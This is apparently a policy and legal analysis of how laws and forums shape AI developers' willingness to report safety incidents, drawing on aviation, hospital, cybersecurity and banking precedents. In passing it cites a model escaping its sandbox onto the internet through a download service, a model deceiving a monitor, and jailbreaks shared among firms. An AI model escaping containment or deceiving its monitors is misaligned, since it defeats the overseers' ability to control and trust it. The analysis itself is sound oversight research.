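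The FAA judged the first year successful and, in the circular's 1969 edition, extended the offer to the end of 1971. It then withdrew the immunity, though the 1972 edition still invited reports and said that the FAA's response would be corrective, not disciplinary. Eisenbraun, again relying on congressional testimony, writes that the number of reports fell dramatically and that the FAA abandoned the programme because it received too few to be useful. If so, an informal assurance encouraged far less reporting than immunity had.

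The evidence is thin, though. Eisenbraun gives no counts and says immunity ended about a year after the programme began, while the circulars show that immunity lasted four years. The testimony came from a hearing where aviation groups were defending the NASA waiver.

Even exact counts from the FAA might have misled people. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987) says the agency cited a falling number of near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe after most air traffic controllers lost their jobs in a 1981 strike. A consumer group used the Freedom of Information Act to get the original reports and found that many had never been entered in the database. This outside check led the FAA to raise its count for 1984 from 299 to 589, although pilots had disclosed nothing new.

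### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

Denmark's figures are better. In 1997, its freedom-of-information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors, records that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. The accident investigation board also stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. Public access therefore discouraged airlines and pilots from reporting, and one overseer from sharing information with another.

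A Danish law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory in civil aviation, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports, and barred prosecutions based on them, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* says that people who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. People who fail to report can be fined.

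The duty applies to both pilots and controllers, so both may have to report the same event. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting it too. A controller therefore has good reason to report before knowing whether the pilot will.

Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it, according to Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Much of this increase came from a broader definition of what to report, which included small deviations from procedure and equipment faults. Reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the true number of these events stayed the same, controllers had previously left roughly 25 to 35 a year unreported. Only some of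 the other 930 or so reports contained useful detail.

Pilots' reports increased by more than 75%. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and still averaged about 3,700 a year in early 2007, so the increase lasted.

The regulator also found from the reports that runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission, mainly involved leisure pilots at a single airport with a complicated layout. It ran a safety campaign, and incursions in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. The drop is more likely to reflect fewer incursions than pilots growing tired of reporting them, because the overall number of reports held steady.

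Denmark introduced the duty, the immunity and the secrecy together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The earlier fall in reports suggests that secrecy mattered by itself. Dekker and Laursen observe that reporting rises greatly when systems become confidential, and falls or stops when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who report. Denmark appears to be one of their examples. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The journalist Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, blamed the prosecution for a 50% drop in reporting.

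### A duty to report with protection for the reporter

The European Union adopted a similar combination. A 2003 directive required member states to set up compulsory, confidential and non-punitive reporting and to exchange information from their databases. Regulation 376/2014 replaced it with more detailed rules. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report specified events within 72 hours, usually to their employer, who then has 72 hours to notify the national authority.

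National authorities must keep personal details out of their databases, which feed a central European database that aviation regulators and accident investigators across the Union can search. Many of these users can take enforcement action, so the regulation also limits what they can do. Member states may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report either. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or very serious disregard of an obvious risk. According to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, the United States has no compulsory scheme like this, and NASA's system partly fills the gap.

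A regulator can also promise restraint when no law requires it, but people may not believe the promise. New Zealand's aviation authority decided to pass information from its safety investigators to its enforcement staff only when someone had been reckless. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, the authority thought many people still hesitated to report because the statute also made carelessness an offence. New York's AI law similarly leaves referrals to officials' judgement.

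### Hospitals and the limits of privilege

American hospitals can report errors under a legal privilege, which keeps the material out of court. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can collect accounts of errors in a separate internal system and send them to a patient safety organisation, which analyses reports from many hospitals. Bodies that license or regulate hospitals cannot serve as patient safety organisations. Patients' lawyers generally cannot obtain the material, and disciplinary boards cannot demand it. A judge can allow its use in a criminal case, but only after reading it privately and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Hospitals and patient safety organisations can also contribute reports to national databases after removing details that identify patients and staff.

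The privilege does not cover medical records or information that a hospital keeps outside the protected system. This became a problem where state law required hospitals to record the same incidents. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a woman who died after spinal surgery asked for a nurse's report of what went wrong. The hospital had created the report within its protected system, but Kentucky's Supreme Court decided that the privilege did not cover information that state rules required in such a report.

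The same court retreated two years later in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, which let a hospital keep its protected material private if it met the state's requirements in another way. But Florida's Supreme Court held in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017) that patients could still see records of harmful incidents that state law required hospitals to keep, because the state constitution gives patients a right to them.

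AI developers would face the same difficulty if Congress created a privileged incident database while state reporting laws remained in force. A developer that wrote one candid account for both the state and the database could lose the privilege for the parts the state required. Its lawyers would probably advise writing two documents, a minimal one for the state and a candid one for the database. That would protect the candid account, but the state might learn less than it does now.

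### What public AI incident databases contain

Several AI incident databases already exist, and none of their operators can punish anyone. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors decide which to include. Wei and Heim found that most of its leading contributors came from civil society. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the web for news stories about AI incidents and classifies them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a chart of the monitor's totals as evidence that incidents are increasing, but those totals also rise when journalists pay more attention to AI.

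These databases have some of the advantages of pooling, because a researcher can search many incidents in one place and notice when several are alike. But they mostly collect events that are already public, so they cannot reveal a near miss that only the developer knows about. For example, a search of news stories in June 2026 would not have found the escape that OpenAI's models had made in May. Wei and Heim add that the entries often lack the information others would need in order to learn from an incident.

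A body that cannot punish developers needs more than that to attract their reports. NASA also had the support of the main aviation organisations, and pilots who reported to it gained protection from FAA penalties. A developer that reports a near miss to a public AI database gets no such protection, and every enforcer can read its account.

### Hiding one company among six

People who report to NASA are hard to identify because they belong to a very large group of pilots and controllers. Even Denmark, a small country, had more than 6,000 licence holders when it introduced its system. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, and only a few other companies build models of comparable ability. If a database removed the developer's name from a report that only those six could have sent, a reader would still have a one-in-six chance of guessing which one sent it. A mention of an unusual test or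 a recent product launch could be enough to identify the developer.

An attorney general wouldn't even have to guess which company filed a report, because writing to six companies with the same question is easy, whereas no aviation regulator could question every pilot. Removing the company's name might still hide its identity from casual readers or hurried journalists, but it offers little protection against an enforcer with the power to demand documents.

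In the earlier model, a developer that expected useful help from a testing institute (b = 10) and faced no chance of discovery if it stayed silent would disclose a near miss only if the chance of a costly referral was below 15%. A random guess among six companies would identify the developer about 17% of the time. These numbers are invented, but with so few companies, de-identification may fail to protect the reports that depend on it most.

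Aviation groups worried about exposing companies, so before endorsing the NASA system they had references to individual airlines removed from the database, along with the make and model of aircraft. Doing the same for AI would often remove the most useful part of the report. Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report on a security incident involving an AI agent should contain. Their suggestions included the agent's memory, its level of autonomy and the tools it used. A full record could also include software versions and message histories. Any engineer who knows the product could recognise it from these details. The experts also warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself.

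Alerts are easier to adapt. Other developers could have learned from OpenAI's experience that a service for downloading approved programs can give a model a way onto the internet. They did not need the model's name or its message logs to check their own systems. A trusted body could keep the full account and send out only the warning, ideally after combining it with similar reports from other companies. There are few companies, but they seem to have had enough episodes for that. If only one developer used the service, though, the warning would still identify that developer.

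Choosing that trusted body is also difficult. NASA is separate from the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA, whereas CAISI belongs to the same department that banned Claude Fable 5. Developers might find it easier to trust an institute in another department or outside government.

NASA's exception for crimes would also need rewriting for an AI incident database. A pilot who descends too early has rarely committed a crime, but a model that enters another company's computers may do something that would be criminal if a person did it deliberately. If the database had to send every possible crime to prosecutors with the developer's name, lawyers would keep many escapes out of it, including some that caused no harm.

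Since a database can't reliably hide which AI company filed a report, the developer would depend more on a waiver of penalties. The FAA can offer pilots a valuable waiver because it controls their licences. No single agency has comparable control over AI developers. Even if the Commerce Department agreed not to restrict a model over a reported near miss, California's Attorney General could still sue over the same event.

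## Legal limits on what the next authority may do with a report

Since no agency can promise leniency on behalf of the others, lawmakers and officials have tried to control what happens after one agency shares a company's report with another. They may require the company's consent before sharing, restrict how the recipient uses the report, shield the company from lawsuits, or keep its lawyers' work confidential. Most examples come from cybersecurity, where companies have long worried that asking one agency for help will alert another that can fine them.

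### Britain's consent rule

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organisations that hackers have attacked. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and can fine the same organisations for poor security. The law firm Slaughter and May recalls in *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU* that clients sometimes asked, "if we tell the NCSC, will it tell the ICO?"

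The two bodies answered with a memorandum of understanding in September 2023, in which the NCSC promised not to give the ICO information from an organisation it is helping unless that organisation consents. According to the law firm Wiggin, the memorandum is a statement of intent and not legally binding. But Reed Smith's *Boosting digital resilience* notes that sharing without consent may breach a statutory duty of GCHQ's director, so the promise has some legal backing.

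Information moves more freely in the other direction. Edgar reported that the ICO gives the NCSC anonymised, aggregated data about incidents, and details of individual cases when they are nationally significant. Companies have little reason to object, because the NCSC cannot fine them. The NCSC can therefore combine what both bodies know without exposing anyone who comes to it for help.

In the earlier model, a consent rule reduces q, the chance of a referral, to zero unless the company consents. It does not affect p, the chance that the event becomes known some other way. The ICO can still hear about a breach from customers or journalists and demand documents. The company must still notify the ICO, normally within 72 hours, if the breach puts people's personal data at risk. The NCSC reminds companies of such duties but will not say whether a particular incident is notifiable, according to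 Lewis Silkin's *What does the new ICO and NCSC cybersecurity MoU mean in practice* (2023).

Inside Privacy's *ICO Encourages Organizations to Cooperate with NCSC* reports that companies that work with the NCSC may receive smaller fines. A company that wants a smaller fine will have to tell the ICO that it asked the NCSC for help, so it may consent to some disclosure.

There is little evidence that the rule changed behaviour. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, wrote that organisations had been reluctant to consult the NCSC because they feared the ICO would find out. That supports the reason for the rule but doesn't show that the rule worked, and Lewis Silkin said its effect "remains to be seen". There appear to be no published figures on whether more companies asked for help afterwards.

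The NCSC had already made this promise in 2019, when it said it would never pass specific information to a regulator without first seeking the victim's consent, according to ITPro's *NCSC will no longer flag security breaches to data regulator*. Lawyers were still hearing the same question four years later, so some companies either hadn't heard of the promise or didn't trust it. The National Crime Agency made a similar commitment in September 2024, according to a legal note that Aleksiev co-wrote.

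An American law from 2002 protects information that companies volunteer about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power plants. According to the U.S. Code, a state or local agency that receives this information may not pass it to anyone else without the written consent of whoever submitted it. The agency may use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate or prosecute a crime. Federal regulations in eCFR's *FOIA exemptions and restrictions on use of PCII* allow regulators to use the information only for purposes that the law permits.

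### What Australia's "limited use" rules permit

Rachel Noble, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, told a parliamentary committee in 2021 about a company whose network was down after an attack. ASD had learned of the attack from news reports. The company was so slow to engage that two weeks later ASD could offer only generic advice, and three months later the network was infected again. Noble was arguing for a different bill, and the company may have stayed silent for reasons other than fear of regulators.

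By 2024 the Australian government was proposing to restrict how agencies could use information that companies volunteered. The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD) *Introduction of legislative change for Limited Use obligation* (2024) says that consultation feedback had highlighted the need for this protection. Parliament passed "limited use" rules in November 2024, one set for ASD and another for the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who manages the response to major incidents.

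The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD) rules cover actual and potential incidents, and information about vulnerabilities, so they protect many near misses. They also cover what a company's lawyers provide on its behalf. ASD tells companies that none of this information can be used for regulatory purposes.

The rules still permit a good deal. After a significant incident, the Coordinator may use or disclose information to help the affected company recover, or for "permitted cyber security purposes", according to the Department of Home Affairs. The Cyber Security Act 2024, published in the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), allows use for:

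- the work of federal and state bodies in responding to, mitigating or resolving a cyber incident
- the Coordinator's own functions under the Act
- informing and advising ministers
- preventing or reducing material risks to critical infrastructure, national security, defence, or social or economic stability
- the functions of intelligence agencies
- the functions of federal enforcement bodies.

Despite the last item, the Act separately bars officials from using the information to investigate or penalise most breaches of the law by the company that was attacked. For example, police can use a report to look for the hackers, but the privacy regulator cannot use it to seek a civil penalty from the company.

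This bar does not cover criminal offences. Investigators may use the report to look into a suspected crime by the company, but courts generally cannot admit it as evidence against the company.

The Act also does not excuse the company's conduct. A regulator can use its ordinary powers to demand the original documents from the company and build a case on those. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australia's 2024 cyber security reforms* (2024) describes the regime as only "nominally" for responding to and resolving the incident, which suggests scepticism about how narrow the limits are.

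The Act also requires businesses above a certain size to tell the government within 72 hours if they pay a ransom to hackers, and it places similar limits on how officials can use those reports. The American state AI laws also require companies to report, but they don't restrict how officials use the reports. Australia has not published figures showing whether its restrictions made companies more forthcoming.

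### Cyber incident reports in the United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators of services such as hospitals and power grids to report serious cyberattacks to the federal cybersecurity agency, but the requirement has not taken effect. The agency missed an October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, and the White House has been reviewing a version since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

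Section 681e of the U.S. Code lets federal agencies use reports for cybersecurity, for dealing with specific threats of death or serious harm, and for prosecuting certain crimes, including the attack itself. But federal, state and local authorities may not use information about an incident to regulate or penalise a company if they obtained that information solely from the company's report to the cybersecurity agency.

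As an exception, an authority can use the report for enforcement if it lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with the cybersecurity agency. A single place to file therefore involves a trade-off, because a company whose report satisfies several regulators saves paperwork but loses protection from each of them.

The law also bars anyone from suing a company merely for submitting a report, and courts cannot admit as evidence the report or any drafts the company wrote solely to prepare it. Plaintiffs can still obtain logs and emails that the company would have had anyway. Another part of the U.S. Code exempts reports from federal, state and local public-records laws, so a report stays exempt if the agency sends it to a state. New York's exemption for AI reports doesn't bind a federal agency that receives one.

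A company that fails to report can lose the protection of the restriction on enforcement. If it ignores the agency's request for information, the agency can issue a subpoena and pass what it receives to the Attorney General or a regulator for a penalty case or prosecution. In the model's terms, the law lowers s, the cost an enforcer imposes after a report, and raises F, the cost of getting caught staying silent. Both changes favour reporting, but there will be no evidence of how much until the duty to report begins.

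### When a liability shield lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to exchange cyber threat indicators, which are signs of an attack, such as the address of a server that hackers are using. Nobody can sue a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the Act prescribes, but customers can still sue over the security failure that let the hackers in. The Act also protects companies from antitrust claims when they share indicators with competitors.

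If a company shares indicators with the federal government, no federal, state or local authority may use them to regulate the company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. Officials may still use them in developing cybersecurity regulations.

Before the Act expired at the end of September 2025, several people predicted that sharing would collapse. CyberScoop's *Here's what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month* quoted a Senate committee aide, Emily Park, who thought the flow of threat information might fall by 80 to 90%. Amy Shuart of the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, expected company lawyers to take over the decision to share from security chiefs, and mostly to refuse. CyberScoop noted that some of the organisations giving warnings benefited from the law.

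The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Nobody appears to have published a count of what companies shared during either lapse, but two people who run sharing organisations have described what they saw.

Errol Weiss, security chief of an organisation where health companies share threat information, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing* that the first lapse had almost no effect on sharing among members. Weiss said the "real hit" was to organisations' willingness to share with the federal government. Federal agencies were also sending back less information, which Weiss attributed partly to the lapse and partly to staff cuts.

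Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share information about attacks. In *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (2025), Daniel warned of serious damage if the law expired. A year after the original expiry, Daniel told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that there hadn't been "too much change", though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

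These accounts are evidence against the most dramatic forecasts. They are weaker evidence on whether protection matters, because both lapses were short and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the law. One Senate bill would have made the protections retroactive. Established members of a sharing group also know and trust each other. If Weiss is right, the lapse mainly affected sharing with the government, which is consistent with companies fearing enforcers more than their peers. But that is one person's impression from a period when agencies were also losing staff whom companies trusted.

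Better statistics might not have settled the matter. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, counts the indicators that went through the government's automated system while the protections were in force:

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants outside the federal government |
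|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 252 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 87 |

The volume collapsed in 2022 largely because one federal agency stopped contributing, citing security concerns about moving its data, as The Record reported. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one private platform joined. Changes that large would hide a moderate effect of a six-week lapse. The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on poor outreach, so legal protection wasn't enough to keep them.

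The lapse probably also understates how much protection would matter for AI, because an indicator mostly describes what an attacker did, whereas a developer's account of a near miss describes the developer's own failure. Weiss wanted a future law to protect information about incidents more explicitly, because company lawyers worry that victims will use that information in class actions. Daniel thought the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but wanted Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

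As of early December 2026, a stopgap keeps the protections in force until 11 December. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups want Congress to extend them through 2035 in the annual defence bill. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has refused a long extension unless it also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A developer cannot base its plans on a protection that may lapse within a week because of an unrelated dispute.

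### How a shared document loses its privilege

Even when an agency keeps a document secret, private plaintiffs may be able to demand a copy from the company. American law lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from opponents in court. But the company usually gives up this privilege if it shows the communication to an outsider, and most courts treat a government agency as one.

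Suppose a developer's lawyers investigate why a model escaped its sandbox, and tell management in a memo that engineers had ignored two earlier warnings. The developer then gives the memo to a testing institute for advice. Because the developer shared the memo, any business the model attacked might be able to obtain it for a lawsuit, even if the institute never shows it to anyone.

In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), a federal appeals court was more protective. A company accused of bribing other firms' purchasing staff had hired lawyers to investigate, and gave their report to the SEC, the markets regulator, under subpoena. One of the other firms then sued and asked for the report. The court decided that the company had waived the privilege only towards the SEC. It reasoned that if the waiver applied to everyone, companies might stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

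Most other appeals courts have rejected this idea, known as selective waiver. In *In re Qwest Communications International* (2006), a telephone company under investigation had given the SEC and the Justice Department more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents, under confidentiality agreements that left the agencies considerable freedom to use the material. The court let shareholders who were suing the company obtain the same pages.

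The judges in *Qwest* were not persuaded that companies need selective waiver to cooperate. Qwest had handed over its documents even though most courts had already rejected the doctrine. This is a fair point about companies facing prosecution, which have strong reasons to please investigators, but it is weak evidence about a developer that could keep a near miss to itself without anyone noticing.

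A developer can reduce the risk by sharing the model's logs and withholding the memo. The privilege covers what a client and lawyer say to each other, not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). But if lawyers ran the investigation, the memo may contain the best analysis of the cause, and the institute would have to work out the cause without it.

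### How Congress protected banks' privileged documents

Banks faced this problem when Congress created a new overseer. Examiners routinely ask banks for sensitive documents, including legal advice. In 2006, Congress let banks give privileged material to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority without waiving the privilege against anyone else. The recipient could still use the material.

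The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011 and took over the supervision of large banks' compliance with consumer protection law. But Congress had not added the bureau to the 2006 list. If a bank gave it a lawyer's memo about overdraft charges, for example, customers suing over those charges might argue that the memo was no longer privileged. A separate law preserves privilege when federal agencies share material with each other, but it did not cover the bureau either, so there was a second risk if the bureau passed the memo to another agency.

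In January 2012, the bureau tried to reassure banks. It argued that it could compel them to produce privileged material and that a company does not waive privilege by surrendering a document under compulsion. It also said it would share confidential supervisory information with law enforcement agencies, including state attorneys general, only in very limited circumstances. It followed with a formal rule that summer.

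Banks still wanted legislation because the bureau could control its own referrals, but a judge in a customer's lawsuit might not accept its reading of the law on privilege. In December 2012, Congress added the bureau to both laws. Banks could then give it privileged documents with the same protection they had with their older regulators, and the bureau could pass those documents to other federal agencies without waiving the privilege.

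This change dealt only with private plaintiffs, so the bureau could still penalise banks for what it read. Nobody seems to have measured how much banks had been holding back. But the banks' objection was specific, and Congress accepted it within 18 months of the bureau's opening. AI testing institutes are also new, and laws that protect disclosures to a list of named agencies will leave them out unless legislators add them.

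### Whether limits shelter wrongdoing

A fair objection to these limits is that they protect companies that deserve punishment. A developer that recklessly switched off its monitoring could report the consequences to a protected recipient, then claim that the enforcer may not use what it knows. A former head of the FAA made a similar complaint about pilots who filed reports to avoid penalties.

Defenders of use restrictions can reply that the enforcer loses nothing if the company would otherwise have stayed silent. That is true of a near miss that left no trace outside the company. But if a victim has already gone to the police, as Hugging Face did, a restriction would mostly reduce the developer's penalty without producing any new information.

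Lawmakers have also written exceptions for serious misconduct. Australia still allows criminal investigations. The American act of 2015 protects only "lawful activities" and activities that a mandatory standard requires, so a regulator may still pursue a company that broke the law. This exception is so broad that it may not reassure companies that are unsure whether they complied, and those companies often have the most to report.

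Officials can also use what they learned from a report even when they may not quote it. A prosecutor who has read one knows which logs to request and which engineer to interview. American criminal law addresses this problem for witnesses who are forced to testify in exchange for immunity. If prosecutors later charge such a witness, *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) requires them to prove that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of the testimony.

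That rule can destroy a legitimate case. In 1987, Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on television under immunity. Prosecutors had sealed the evidence they already held and tried to avoid the broadcasts. A jury convicted North on three counts, but an appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990, partly because witnesses might have drawn on the televised testimony. If every reader of an AI incident report could taint a later case this way, attorneys general would have good reason to refuse such reports.

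Most reporting laws therefore protect the report but not the underlying facts. The 2022 act restricts only information that an authority obtained "solely" from a report, and the 2015 act allows officials to use information lawfully disclosed through another channel, even if it duplicates a protected disclosure. An attorney general who hears from an employee that a developer switched off a monitor can investigate, even if the developer has already reported it.

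A use restriction protects developers less if it lets the enforcer rebuild the case from other evidence. In the earlier illustration, the restriction cut the enforcer's penalty from 40 to 10, and a developer facing pooled oversight chose to disclose. If the enforcer could still impose the full 40 after rebuilding the case, that developer would disclose only if it thought the chance of this was below about 39%.

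A report of a near miss that nobody outside could discover is harder to protect. When the institute's help was worth 10 to the developer, the developer lost 18 by disclosing under pooled oversight. If a restriction cut the penalty to 10, the developer would break even, so even a small chance that an official would use the report as a lead would keep it silent. Under a consent rule like the NCSC's, the report would not reach the enforcer without the developer's agreement, and the developer would gain 6 by asking for help.

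## Joint forums of developers and authorities

Each developer in a joint forum shares its own warnings and keeps receiving warnings from the others in return. Because the forum is voluntary, a developer can leave without being fined, whereas a state can fine a large developer that ignores a reporting law.

In the earlier model, the warnings a company expects from other members add to b, the benefit of disclosure. That benefit shrinks as members leave, so one departure can cause others. Suppose that six companies belong to a forum and each gains 2 from every other member that shares, or 10 in all. An enforcer then joins, and sharing now costs the six companies 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The company with a cost of 11 leaves. The remaining five then gain only 8 each, so the company with a cost of 9 also leaves. The departures continue until only one company is left. If every cost were half as large,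 all six would stay.

The example assumes that a company must share to hear from the others. Real forums can rarely require this, because a member that shares nothing may have nothing to share. An unhappy company may therefore keep attending but stop sharing, which outsiders would find harder to notice than a resignation.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricted sharing to member companies at first and set out three categories:

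- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting its training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to steal, break into or manipulate a model, including details of who might be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

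Near misses fit these categories only partly. A company whose model escaped its sandbox could describe the software flaw as a vulnerability and the escape as a capability. If its staff had also ignored two alerts, that mistake would not clearly belong in any category, though other companies might learn the most from it.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive, including detecting threats, testing models, planning for incidents, improving safeguards and training models to close known safety gaps. A company can therefore use a rival's jailbreak to strengthen its own filters, but not to build a better product. The list does not mention passing information to a government. It restricts how competitors use each other's information, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Amazon from telling officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak,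 because Amazon's own researchers had found it in a public model.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" requests, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

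Outsiders cannot check much of this. The Forum has not published the agreement, the number of items shared or a breakdown by company, so one member might supply nearly all the items. It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI warned the other members that its models had reached the internet through a download service.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies share information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who train models on the outputs of American ones. Journalists have described this use of the Forum in more detail than any other. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that this copying is dangerous because the copies gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. It also costs the American companies business, so this use of the Forum is partly commercial. Their cooperation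 shows that rivals will share information about a common opponent, which is easier than telling each other about their own failures.

Members have reasons to limit sharing even when no enforcer is present. Some details in the results of biological safety tests could help someone cause harm, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme for deciding who should see those results.

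### Whether reporting duties would make members go quiet

The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. This is plausible under the New York and Illinois laws, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start their 72-hour deadlines. Suppose company A tells the forum how its model deceived a monitor. Company B searches its own logs, finds the same behaviour and now has three days to decide whether it must tell the state. B's lawyers might have preferred not to know about the behaviour, and A's presentation could later help prove when A knew the facts.

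But A would have had to report a critical safety incident even if it had never joined the forum, and the state definitions of such incidents exclude most of what members would discuss. The warning applies more strongly to a rule that gave regulators automatic access to everything members said, which none of the three state laws does.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have a stake in the prediction, gives no example of a company holding back for this reason. The best independent support is Errol Weiss's impression that when protections for sharing cybersecurity information lapsed in 2025, health companies became warier of the federal government but not of each other.

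Exempting everything companies share in a forum would create the opposite problem, because a developer could describe a serious incident to five rivals and then claim it no longer had to tell the state. If the duty to report depends only on what happened, joining a forum neither creates nor removes it.

### Antitrust and safety cooperation

Competing companies also have to worry about antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that US courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices, limit output or divide up markets. The courts judge other kinds of cooperation by their effects.

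A safety motive does not excuse a restriction on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law.

Sharing a jailbreak carries far less antitrust risk than fixing prices. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. If six AI companies agreed to delay their models until all had passed a safety test, the legal risk would be much greater, because the agreement would limit output. A candid discussion of a dangerous capability in an unreleased model carries a risk between these two, since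 it may reveal the developer's plans to its competitors.

Companies can ask the FTC or the Justice Department for an opinion, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency. Anthropic has called for official guidance on safety coordination, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) also asks for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law.

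It is unclear how much cooperation antitrust law prevents. Just Security blames it for the lack of a coordinated response to the copying of American models, but Bloomberg Law found three rivals cooperating on that problem. Companies also have reasons besides safety to want more freedom to talk to competitors. Antitrust law probably slows cooperation and leads lawyers to limit the scope of that cooperation. The Forum's small membership is a more obvious limit, since it excludes SpaceXAI and all the start-ups, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

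### A federal clearinghouse for software flaws

Some newer forums include the government. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to work with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities (Federal Register). The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle (White House, 2026). The Treasury manages it with help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Defense Department, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

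Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws that AI systems have found, removes duplicates and decides which are most urgent. It then sends selected reports to a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where the people who found a flaw can work with the software's maker on a fix. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the university has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988 and that the platform accepts some reports anonymously.

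A company chooses whether to submit a flaw, but no published rule lets it control where the information goes next. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Two weeks later, the law firm K&L Gates still found no guidance on confidentiality and advised companies to consider whether regulators might use their submissions.

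The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may restrict that use, but K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. The Software Engineering Institute must also fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department. A later law-firm alert, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), suggested that contracts with participants could fill some of the gaps.

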